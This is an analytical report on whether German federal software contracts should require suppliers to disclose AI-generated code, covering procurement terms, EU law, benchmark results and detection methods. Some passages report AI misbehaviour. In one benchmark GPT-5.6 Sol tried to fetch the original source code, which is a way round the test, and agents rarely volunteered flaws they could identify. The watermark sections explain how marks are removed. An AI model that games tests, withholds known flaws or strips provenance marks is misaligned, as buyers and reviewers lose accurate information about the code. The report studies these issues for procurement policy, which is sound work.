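Some of the coverage goes further on disclosure than the government's answer. Hesse opens by saying that the government is "forgoing" ("verzichtet") a disclosure duty, which sounds like a decision against one. In his account of the answer, however, the government only describes the current standard terms, the EVB-IT, which contain no such duty.

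The government's reported answer on a duty to disclose AI-generated code supports "the terms do not provide for it", not "we reject it". Its reason was that the quality of the finished software matters, whatever tool the programmer used. That explains why the government can do without a duty, but not why a duty would do harm. If it had rejected one, one would expect it to object to something, such as the burden on suppliers or the difficulty of checking what they declare. The answer also contains no plan to change the terms. On this reading, an official could ask a supplier about AI without contradicting government policy.

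The government had taken a similar position on texts in July. Its answer to the Left party about speeches written with AI (Bundestag printed paper 21/7443) said that AI-generated content as a rule needs no further label if people have checked its substance, editing and quality. A ministry can find out whether its own staff did this for a speech, but it can't easily find out whether a supplier's programmers read the code they delivered.

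### The standard form and its tick-boxes

The EVB-IT consist of general terms and a form in which the buyer ticks boxes and fills in blanks. One recent example is *Vertrag über IT-Dienstleistungen* (2026), a draft contract for a tender by Bundesdruckerei, a state-owned company that makes passports and identity cards. Bundesdruckerei wanted a supplier to run and develop CloudPDF, an application that issues digital school-leaving certificates with electronic seals.

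In this contract, Bundesdruckerei's own text and its annexes take priority over the EVB-IT general terms. A buyer could therefore add a disclosure duty without waiting for the standard terms to be revised. The form has a blank for further rules under "data protection, confidentiality and security". An official could use it, for example, to require the supplier to state with each delivery which files an AI tool mainly wrote and who reviewed them.

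Clause 10 of the form covers the source code, the version of a program that people can read and change. Judging by the options, the supplier normally has to save the current version every day. The buyer can name its own storage system, agree on a longer interval such as a week, or ask for a copy on a data carrier each month. Bundesdruckerei ticked none of these boxes in the draft, but it can still get the code because another clause lets it demand everything the supplier has produced so far, at any time and in a common format.

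The same clause has a checkbox for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. If the buyer ticks it, the supplier must provide an SBOM for the current version, in line with BSI's technical guideline TR-03183-2. Bundesdruckerei left this box empty too, though the service description in the annex could still require an SBOM.

The SBOM box is fairly new. The scholarship foundation Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes used an older version of the form, from April 2018, for its *Vertrag über IT-Dienstleistungen* (2025). In that version, the heading of clause 10 is "Quellcode" (source code) and doesn't mention an SBOM. So the public bodies that maintain the EVB-IT have already added one optional duty that makes software more transparent, and they could add an optional box for AI-generated code in the same way.

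An SBOM in its usual form doesn't show which code was AI-generated. Under BSI's guideline, it lists details such as each component's name, version, creator and licence, and shows which components depend on which others. If a supplier's programmer has an AI assistant write a module, the SBOM still lists the supplier as the creator. The common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, allow extra remarks, so a supplier could record the use of AI there, but it has no reason to unless the buyer asks.

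### Security agreements and ITZBund's extra clauses

Bundesdruckerei attached a separate security agreement to the CloudPDF contract. Bundesdruckerei's *Sicherheitsvereinbarung für Auftragnehmer* does not mention AI, but several of its rules affect AI-generated code:

- The supplier must follow existing standards for secure programming and document that it does so.
- It must check the code it uses for security problems, including malicious software, and provide evidence of the checks.
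- If Bundesdruckerei wants security reviews of the code, the two sides agree on them and the supplier hands over the results.
- Bundesdruckerei may audit the supplier or have someone else do it.

All of these apply whether a person or a model wrote the code, and the government makes a similar argument. The main contract enforces them with a penalty for each breach of the security rules. Bundesdruckerei sets the amount, and a court can review it.

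The agreement also gives the buyer ways to learn about AI use. If Bundesdruckerei asks a supplier to report on its own security, the supplier has to use Bundesdruckerei's template, which could include a question about coding assistants.

The confidentiality rules may matter even more. The supplier must instruct its staff not to pass Bundesdruckerei's information to third parties without consent. Many coding assistants send parts of the program, and sometimes error messages or test data, to an outside company's computers, so a programmer who uses one on CloudPDF might need Bundesdruckerei's permission. Bundesdruckerei could even argue that the new code counts as its own information, since it acquires the rights to the supplier's work as soon as that work exists. A careful supplier would ask first, and Bundesdruckerei would then learn about the assistant. A supplier that runs a model on its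 own machines sends nothing to a third party, so it would not have this reason to ask.

Hesse doesn't describe ITZBund's extra clauses for sensitive software development. They may resemble Bundesdruckerei's security agreement, with its reviews, evidence and audits, but they could also restrict AI tools. The clauses apply only to sensitive projects, so they presumably wouldn't cover an ordinary web form for a federal office, although a flaw in it can give an attacker a way into more important systems.

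Hesse reports that employees are to receive training, in line with the law, before they use AI coding assistants. This probably refers to the AI Act's rule on AI literacy, which took effect in February 2025. Hesse mentions the training directly after ITZBund's clauses, so he seems to mean federal staff, not suppliers' programmers. Training could also help federal staff who inspect purchased software, if it covers the mistakes AI assistants typically make.

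### Who pays for a flaw

German law has no special liability rule for AI-generated code. When a supplier promises a finished program, the program is defective if it lacks the agreed qualities or doesn't work as the buyer can expect. A security hole can be a defect whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but using AI to write the code is itself a defect only if the contract forbids it. If the supplier promises only its services, the buyer can generally bring a claim only for a breach of duty, such as careless work.

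The amount a supplier pays can also depend on how careless it was. Under the CloudPDF contract, the supplier has unlimited liability if it acted intentionally or with gross negligence. For slight negligence, it is liable only if it breaches an essential duty, and then only for foreseeable, typical damage, which the contract limits to three times the value of the order.

Suppose an order is worth €500,000 and a flaw causes €4 million of damage. The supplier pays at most €1.5 million if it was slightly negligent, but could owe the full €4 million if it was grossly negligent. A court might well find gross negligence if the supplier delivered security-critical code that nobody had read, so up to €2.5 million could depend on how the code was produced. The buyer would have to get evidence of that from the supplier, which has every reason to withhold it.

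The contract covers copyright more thoroughly. The supplier guarantees that its work infringes no one else's rights and must cover third-party claims even if it was not at fault. This protects Bundesdruckerei if a model reproduces protected code from its training data. The supplier also grants exclusive rights to use the work, but only "insofar as" copyright protects it. German copyright requires a human's own intellectual creation, so code that a model wrote with little human input may have no protection, and Bundesdruckerei would then be paying for exclusive rights that don't exist.

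### One module, mostly written by AI

Suppose a federal authority orders a module that lets citizens upload documents and view them later. The supplier's programmer describes the task to an AI assistant, which writes 9,000 of the module's 10,000 lines. She tests whether uploading works, reads perhaps half of the code and delivers it. The module checks that a user has logged in, but not that the document belongs to that user. Anyone with an account can therefore read other people's documents, such as tax returns, by changing a number in the web address.

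The authority used a contract like Bundesdruckerei's, ticked the SBOM box and agreed on a code review. It now has the following documents:

| Document | What the authority learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | What the module does, if someone reads it | Who or what wrote each line |
| Saved daily versions | When each part of the code appeared | Whether the programmer read it |
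| SBOM | The outside components and their versions | How the supplier's own 10,000 lines came about |
| Security evidence | Which standards, checks and reviews the supplier reports | How closely the reviewers looked |
| Guarantee of rights | That the supplier covers claims by others | Whether the model copied anything |
| Invoice and record of work | How many hours the supplier charged | How much of the work the assistant did |

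The source code is the most valuable of these documents, and the authority doesn't need to know who wrote it to find the flaw. A tester with two accounts could find it in minutes by trying to open one user's document from the other account. This is the best support for the government's position, but someone has to think of the test. Reading the whole module would take 25 hours at 400 lines an hour, a fast pace for a security review. An authority that can spare only five hours has to choose where to look, and it would help to know which half of the code no human had read.

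The daily versions might give the authority a clue. If 6,000 lines appeared in one afternoon, nobody typed them. But the programmer could have copied them from an older project, and she could have used an assistant for many small changes that look ordinary. Some assistants add their name to the record of each change, but a supplier can usually switch this off.

Models sometimes invent the name of a software package, and attackers can publish a malicious package under that name. If the programmer installed one, it should appear in the SBOM, where the authority could spot it. Even a perfect SBOM would not reveal the missing check for the document's owner, because that flaw is in the supplier's own code.

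Faster development by suppliers, the benefit the government points to, doesn't automatically make software cheaper for the state. The CloudPDF contract pays the supplier by the hour, so if an AI assistant cuts a job from 40 hours to 10, an honest bill should fall by three quarters. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier keeps the saving unless the buyer knew about the assistant and negotiated a lower price.

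### The AI Act's rules on generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties for AI-generated content. They began to apply in August 2026, but none clearly requires a software supplier to tell its customer about AI-generated code.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way so that others can detect that it came from AI. The article doesn't mention computer code. Code is arguably text because it consists of written characters. The argument against including it is that the rule exists to protect people from deception by synthetic content, and code such as a sorting function doesn't deceive anyone. The article also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, and this exemption might cover an assistant that completes half-written lines.

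Even under the broad reading, the duty would fall on the company that offers the AI system, such as OpenAI, not on a supplier that uses it to write software. A mark in the code would help a federal authority only if it remained there and the authority had a tool to detect it.

Hesse's site mobiFlip reported on 6 October that OpenAI would put an invisible watermark called Textgrain into suitable texts from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU. Codex is OpenAI's coding assistant, but it also writes explanations and summaries, so "suitable texts" need not include the program code itself.

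Watermarks are hard to hide in code. A common method for text nudges the model towards certain words where several would do, so that a detector later finds those words more often than chance would predict. An essay offers many such choices, but most symbols in a program have to be exactly right, which leaves fewer places for the signal. A programmer can also weaken the signal by renaming variables or having another model rewrite the code. If the supplier delivers only the compiled program, the original wording is gone.

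Article 50(4) is even less applicable. It covers deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. A module for uploading documents is neither. The duty to disclose such text also does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The government relied on this exception in July, and a supplier who reviewed its code could make a similar argument even if the rule did cover software.

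The Act comes closer to covering AI-generated code in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide who receives social benefits. The provider must document how it developed the system, including, where relevant, its use of pre-trained systems or tools from other companies. One could read this as covering a coding assistant. But the documentation is mainly for the authorities that enforce the Act, and most government software is not a high-risk AI system.

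### The Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's model clauses

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software that companies sell on its own. From 11 December 2027, when most of the act starts to apply, manufacturers will have to assess the security risks of their products, repair flaws during a support period and draw up an SBOM that covers at least the components the product directly depends on. Since 11 September 2026, they have already had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

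These duties apply equally to code from a person and code from a model. Manufacturers have to take care when they use third-party components, but the Act doesn't classify a coding assistant's output as such a component. Most suppliers will probably treat it as their own code. Manufacturers have to show the SBOM to the supervisory authorities on request, but they don't have to give it to customers. The box in the EVB-IT form remains useful after 2027 because it gives the buyer a right to the SBOM.

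The Cyber Resilience Act may do more for the security of the upload module than a label would. It requires manufacturers to protect data against unauthorised access, which the module fails to do. Member states must also take the security requirements into account when they buy products covered by the Act, and a federal buyer could rely on this to demand proof of testing. But the Act doesn't cover everything the state uses. For example, if ITZBund writes a program for its own use and never puts it on the market, the manufacturers' duties generally don't apply.

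The name of the EU's model clauses for buying AI makes them sound more suitable here than they are. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary, and a buyer can add them to a contract to regulate matters such as training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

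The clauses govern the purchase of AI systems, regardless of how the supplier wrote the software. A ministry can use them to buy a chatbot even if people wrote all of its code, but they don't fit the purchase of the upload module, although an AI wrote nine tenths of it. A lawyer could borrow their wording on documentation for a disclosure clause, but would have to redefine what the supplier must document.

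### Disclosure rules in other countries

The better-known foreign rules on suppliers' use of AI mostly let the buyer decide what to ask for. In 2024, the British government published guidance with optional questions for departments to ask bidders, including whether they will use AI to deliver the service. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to consider whether a particular contract should require the supplier to disclose its use of AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers model clauses on sellers' use of AI that buyers can include in their contracts.

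An American agency that requires disclosure in one contract creates a duty only for that supplier. German federal offices can already do the same. Unlike Germany, the British, American and Australian governments remind their buyers of this option, and two of them supply suitable wording.

China has had a general labelling duty since September 2025, but it applies to text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes in online services, not to software that the state buys. None of these four countries requires suppliers to mark AI-generated code in all the software they sell to the government, though a smaller country or an American state may have a stricter rule.

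In Switzerland, industry moved first when the associations SwissICT and Swico revised several clauses of their model IT contracts in June 2026 to reflect developments in AI and cybersecurity, according to Netzwoche's *SwissICT und Swico aktualisieren ICT-Modellverträge* (2026). Private associations can't impose a duty on suppliers to the state, but model contracts can spread quickly if many companies use them. A public buyer would find it easier to get a disclosure clause from suppliers who already accept similar terms from private customers.

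## Would disclosure make government software safer?

A label that says only that AI wrote the code would probably make federal software slightly safer, but it would help less as AI writes more of the code. AI-generated code often has security flaws, but so does human-written code, and the evidence doesn't settle which is worse. A buyer would learn more if the supplier also stated which tool it used, who read the code and how they tested it. The buyer could check much of that against the supplier's records, but very little by looking at the code.

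### How secure AI-generated code is in tests

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in security-relevant situations and found that about 40 percent of the code it suggested was vulnerable. At that time, Copilot only completed a few lines at once. Today's coding agents read a whole project, edit many files and run their own tests, so the 2021 figure is a poor estimate of how often their code is vulnerable.

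*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent agents on 150 flaws, most of them from public records of flaws in real software. For each flaw, the researchers removed the surrounding code and asked an agent to write it again from a description that said what the code should do but didn't mention security. They made three tasks from each flaw, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks in seven programming languages. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

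Wu and colleagues also repeated the test on four of the models with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |
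| Kimi-K3 | 16.4% | Not tested |

Without the added sentence, the code worked in 74 to 91 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. An office that tests only whether its software works would therefore have accepted most of the vulnerable versions. The government's argument about the quality of the finished software holds only if somebody tests it for security.

These results don't mean that three quarters of all AI-generated code is insecure, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases and every task concerns a place where a serious flaw had already occurred. The test also can't show that AI is worse than people, because all 150 cases were selected from ones the original developers got wrong.

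The agents did best with memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved area, which they avoided in 34 percent of attempts. They succeeded in only 18 percent of attempts when the program had to check users' permissions, and in less than 1 percent when it had to decide which information to withhold. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of knowledge required. A careful programmer adds a length check out of habit, but restricting access requires thinking about who will use the program and how someone might abuse it. The upload module that let citizens open each other's tax returns had an access-control flaw. It would make sense for a reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a module to check the permissions first.

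Tests from 2025 gave similar results. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable flaws in more than 70 percent of the working code that agents wrote. The share for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 72 percent, based on figures from Wu and colleagues. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) placed agents in situations where human developers had once introduced a flaw. It used 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects, and the best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code 23.8 percent of the time, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

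The studies used different tasks, and Wu and colleagues picked hard ones, so the similar numbers don't show that the models have not improved. The other evidence on progress is mixed. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a report by Wessling in which 45 percent of samples failed security tests and newer, larger models did no better. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which newer generations produce fewer flaws, but still many. Sun and colleagues tested the newest models in any of these studies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

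### Agents copy flaws from the code around them

Suppliers to the state often extend old software, and Sun and colleagues studied what happens when that software has flaws. They took 20 places in well-known C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred and had agents write the missing code. Each task came in two versions with the same assignment, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other.

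All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by 35 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91 percent of attempts with secure examples and 42 percent with insecure ones. A general reminder about security raised these figures to 100 and 68 percent. The gap grew when Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the existing project's style.

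In a separate experiment, three of the models wrote 96 small web applications next to finished applications that they didn't need for the task. Insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of results that were both correct and secure by only 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbouring applications. The danger therefore seems much greater when an agent has to build on existing code than when it merely has access to it.

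The same tool can therefore be fairly safe in one federal project and quite dangerous in another. A label reading "written with GPT-5.6 Sol" would not distinguish the two. A federal office would also want to know whether the code the agent built on was sound. Repairing old flaws before ordering an extension may improve safety more than any label would.

### AI as a reviewer

Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents to check the vulnerable code they had just written. The agents identified the specific flaw in 70 percent of cases on average, with GPT-6 Astra at 76 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 64 percent. But they rarely mentioned it unasked. Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in 12 percent of its final messages on vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

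So a supplier that asks its agent "Does it contain any bugs?" before delivery could catch many flaws at almost no cost. But the 70 percent figure probably overstates how well this check works. Sun and colleagues asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so an agent that reported bugs in everything would have caught every flaw. The result doesn't show how often an agent would wrongly flag good code.

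Using a second model may help more, because models make different mistakes. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote secure code for about a quarter of the 450 tasks. At least one of the two succeeded on 162 tasks, or 36 percent, and at least one of all six models tested succeeded on 44 percent. These figures are for writing code, and a model that can write a secure version won't necessarily notice what is wrong with another model's version.

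According to *PRECEPT* (2026), agents that have fixed a flaw often introduce one of the same type in a later session, even when they have notes from earlier work or published rules for secure programming. A supplier would therefore need to repeat the security check with every delivery.

An office could require such checks and the one-sentence reminder from every supplier that uses AI. It would have to ask suppliers whether they use AI, but it wouldn't need a label on each file.

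### AI-generated code in real projects

Field data are more favorable to AI than the tests are. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a program's maintainers can accept or reject. Five commercial agents submitted 33,596 of them to public projects on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025, and people submitted the rest.

For 8,933 of these proposals, Kraishan searched the new code for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the program. He found at least one in 2.9 percent of the agents' proposals and 4.6 percent of the human ones. The differences between products were larger than the difference between AI and people:

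| Author | Proposals with a suspicious pattern | Accepted proposals later undone |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| People | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Devin, another agent, had the highest share of its accepted proposals undone within 90 days, at 14.5 percent. Claude Code's high rate of suspicious patterns is based on only 241 proposals, and its typical proposal was about eight times as long as the others, which left more room for such patterns. Kraishan warns that procurement decisions would hide these differences if they treated AI-generated code as a single category. If he is right, knowing which tool and version produced the code is more useful to a buyer than knowing only that AI was used.

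Field data and tests can differ so much for several reasons. Most changes to a program have little to do with security, whereas every task in the tests involves it. People also choose what to give an agent, and may keep the difficult parts for themselves. Kraishan's search covered eight types of weakness that leave a recognisable pattern in the code. A missing check of who owns a document leaves no such pattern, so his method would have missed the flaw in the upload module.

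*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) supports the idea that people write the difficult parts themselves. It ran a detector on the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and found AI-generated code mostly in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people wrote most of the core logic and security settings. The study's data end in 2025, and agents have since taken on larger jobs. According to figures that Sun and colleagues quote, 68 percent of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily in 2026, and agents generate 75 percent of Google's new code.

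### What a label would save in review work

The main practical argument for disclosure is that federal offices can't review all their code closely, so a label would show them which code to check. Whether that works depends on how much more often AI-generated code is flawed than human-written code, and on how much of it there is.

Suppose an authority receives 1,000 software modules and reviews only those labeled as AI-written. In this hypothetical example, 20 percent of the AI-written modules and 10 percent of the others have a serious flaw, and a review always finds it.

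| Share of modules with a label | Flawed modules in total | Found by reviewing the labelled modules | Found by reviewing as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 130 | 60 (46%) | 39 (30%) |
| 50% | 150 | 100 (67%) | 75 (50%) |
| 90% | 190 | 180 (95%) | 171 (90%) |

If the authority reviews only the 30 percent of modules that are labelled, it finds almost half of the flawed ones. At 25 hours per review, this takes 7,500 hours instead of 25,000. That is a benefit, but 70 flawed modules go into use without review.

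When 90 percent of the modules are labelled, the authority finds almost all the flaws but saves only a tenth of the work. It would find nearly as many by checking 900 modules chosen at random. Under these assumptions, the label's advantage over a random choice peaks at about 17 percentage points when 41 percent of the modules carry it, and then shrinks. If suppliers to the federal government generate anything like as much of their code with AI as Google does, they have already passed that point.

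The result also depends on AI-generated code being worse than human code. At Kraishan's rates of suspicious patterns, 2.9 percent for agents and 4.6 percent for people, the label would be a poor guide. If 30 percent of modules were labelled, reviewing those would find only 21 percent of the modules with a suspicious pattern, fewer than reviewing the same number at random. Suspicious patterns are not the same as serious flaws, but an authority that doesn't know which set of rates applies to its suppliers can't be sure that its reviewers should focus on the labelled modules.

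Suppliers may also fail to declare all their AI-written code. If 300 modules are AI-written but the suppliers declare only half, the authority reviews 150 modules and finds 30 of the 130 flawed ones, or 23 percent. It may then trust the other 850 more than it should.

A label showing whether a person has reviewed the code could work better. In the case with 900 AI-written modules, 180 of them flawed, suppose nobody has read 200 of the 900 and half of those 200 are flawed. By reviewing those 200, the authority would find 100 of all 190 flawed modules, or 53 percent, with a fifth of the work of reviewing every module. The 50 percent flaw rate is invented, and the real rate may be lower. But the label would be useful even if AI wrote all the code, because people would still review some modules more closely than others.

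### Tracing a flaw to a tool

Disclosure could also help after delivery. If researchers discover that a model tends to make a certain mistake, an office with good records could look up which of its programs that model wrote. *AI Code in the Wild* reports nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, and suggests that the same model wrote them, rather than the same programmer. Wu and colleagues had security experts examine 20 failed attempts by each model and found distinct habits. GLM-5.3, for example, sometimes wrote security checks that the program never called.

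But an office that has the source code can search for the mistake itself. The search would also find the same mistake where a person made it or copied it from the internet, and it would work even if the supplier's records were dishonest or incomplete. The model may not be the original source of the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain their vulnerable code, about three quarters of the explanations cited similar code elsewhere in the project that the agent had followed.

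Records of which AI tool was used are more useful when a mistake is hard to search for, for instance because it looks different each time or the office has only the compiled program. The records would have to include the model's version, since a supplier's assistant may switch to a new model several times during one contract. The supplier could record this automatically with little extra work.

### Copyright and responsibility

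Models sometimes reproduce existing programs. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often rewrote the original project's code from memory, including the flaw, and that Claude Fable 5 produced more word-for-word copies than any of the other five models. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the project's original source code in half of its attempts and failed only because the test computers had no network access. A supplier's agent normally has internet access and could put somebody else's code into a federal program, with licence conditions that nobody has read.

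A disclosure duty would alert the buyer to this risk, but software that compares code with known projects would find the actual copies, including those made by people. Contracts such as Bundesdruckerei's already make the supplier pay if a third party claims infringement.

Disclosure matters more for the exclusive rights an authority pays for, which may not exist if a model wrote the code with little human input. Testing the finished program can't show how much a person contributed, so the authority has a good reason to ask, although the answer won't make the software safer.

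Disclosure could also make suppliers more careful. If a supplier has to state that a named person read every security-relevant file, somebody has to sign that statement, and a false one would help the buyer prove gross negligence later. A supplier that only has to state that it used AI is under much less pressure, because that statement can be true whether or not anyone has read the code.

Officials might rely on the label instead of reviewing the code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research by Ji and colleagues that developers trust AI output too much, skip critical checks and rate it as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary. An official who receives a list of AI-written files might take it as proof that the supplier has dealt with the risk, and might also approve the unlisted files without checking them. According to *AI Code in the Wild*, flaws introduced by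 AI stay in programs longer and spread to more files when people review the changes only superficially.

### Where AI authorship begins

A disclosure duty would also have to define "AI-generated", which is difficult. A programmer may write a function herself, have an agent rearrange it, correct two lines and let the agent add error handling. If one suggested line is enough for a label, nearly every file will have one, and the label will save almost no work. If the threshold is "mostly AI-written", suppliers will have to measure a share that changes with every edit, and a file that is 51 percent AI-written will get a label while one at 49 percent won't.

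A supplier could record events instead, such as "agent created this file on 3 March" and "J. Weber reviewed it on 5 March". It would then not have to work out who wrote which part of the finished text. Programmers' version control software already stores who changed what and when. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, take this approach and ask contributors to describe each change and include the name of any AI tool they used.

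### Why the code itself is poor evidence

A buyer can try to use a detector to check a supplier's claim that it used no AI. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose language models on code from people and from seven AI models. Two of the dedicated detectors called almost everything AI-generated and were right half the time, no better than chance. The general-purpose models did better, but their reliability depended on which model had written the code and how the tester phrased the question. A detector that works today may fail when suppliers switch to a new model.

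*AICD Bench* (2026) found that detectors do particularly badly on code that people and AI wrote together, which is probably the normal case at a software company. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes a detector that tries to locate the AI-written parts. It wrongly flagged 17 percent of lines in human-written code, though it wrongly flagged whole files far less often. In a module of 10,000 lines written entirely by people, it would mark about 1,700 lines as AI-generated, too many errors for any authority to impose a contractual penalty on that basis.

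Watermarks should be more reliable, because the AI company adds the signal on purpose. It is unclear, though, whether OpenAI's Textgrain watermark, announced on 5 October 2026, covers program code. The headline *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) mentions code, but *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not specify which ChatGPT and Codex output is eligible.

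Rijo's figures come from OpenAI and are for ordinary text. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked passages, the detector recognised about 80 percent of marked 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology, and 95 percent of 400-token ones. When a quarter of the words were changed, it recognised only 17 percent. It also did substantially worse on mathematics, which, like code, leaves little choice of words.

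According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark can use free choices such as the wording of comments, the explanatory notes that programmers leave for each other, but it has a "negligible effect on the actual code produced". A supplier could remove most of the signal by deleting the comments before delivery, without changing how the program runs. In *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025), Lin, Xin and colleagues try to solve this by placing the mark in the parts of the code that allow a choice. But in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), a mark in the code itself survived only 33 percent of rewrites by the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly because the rewrites were incomplete.

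Even a perfectly reliable watermark would leave gaps in disclosure. Companies that build coding assistants on OpenAI's API get the watermark only if they switch it on, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens, which might be 20 lines of a program. Anthropic marks output worldwide, including from Claude Code, but its watermark can't distinguish code that Claude wrote from code that Claude heavily edited.

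A federal office would also need access to the detectors. OpenAI is limiting its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations for now. Anthropic offers its own to groups such as regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. BSI might qualify, but an ordinary office that buys software probably would not. An office with access would have good reason to ask questions if a detector found a mark in code that a supplier had declared entirely human-written, but it would learn almost nothing if the detector found no mark.

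### Checking the supplier's records

Development records are better evidence. A coding agent can keep a log of the files it read, the commands it ran and the changes it made. Sun and colleagues learned from such logs that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to fetch the original source code, an attempt nobody could have detected from the finished program. A buyer could use the logs to see which old file an agent had copied a flaw from, or whether it had run any security tests.

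Voluntary labels are no substitute for required disclosure. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for files whose comments named an AI tool. They found 82,413 files, almost 92 percent of which named ChatGPT, but considered these only a fraction of the AI-assisted code on GitHub. Programmers who label their code may also be more careful than those who don't, so flaw rates in labelled files could be misleading.

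Logs have weaknesses too. They show that someone used an agent, but a missing log doesn't prove that nobody did, since a programmer can paste in code generated with a private AI account. Suppliers may object that the logs contain trade secrets or other customers' data. A log may also show that a reviewer approved a change after eight seconds, but if the file was open for an hour, the log can't show how closely anyone read it.

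A buyer can check a random sample instead of reading all the logs. Suppose a supplier delivers 200 modules and has made false declarations about 40 of them. If the buyer picks ten at random and compares each declaration with the logs, it has about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 40. This only works if the supplier keeps the logs from the first day, because it can't reconstruct them honestly afterwards. Bundesdruckerei's security agreement already lets it audit its suppliers, so it would mainly have to add a rule on which records they must keep.
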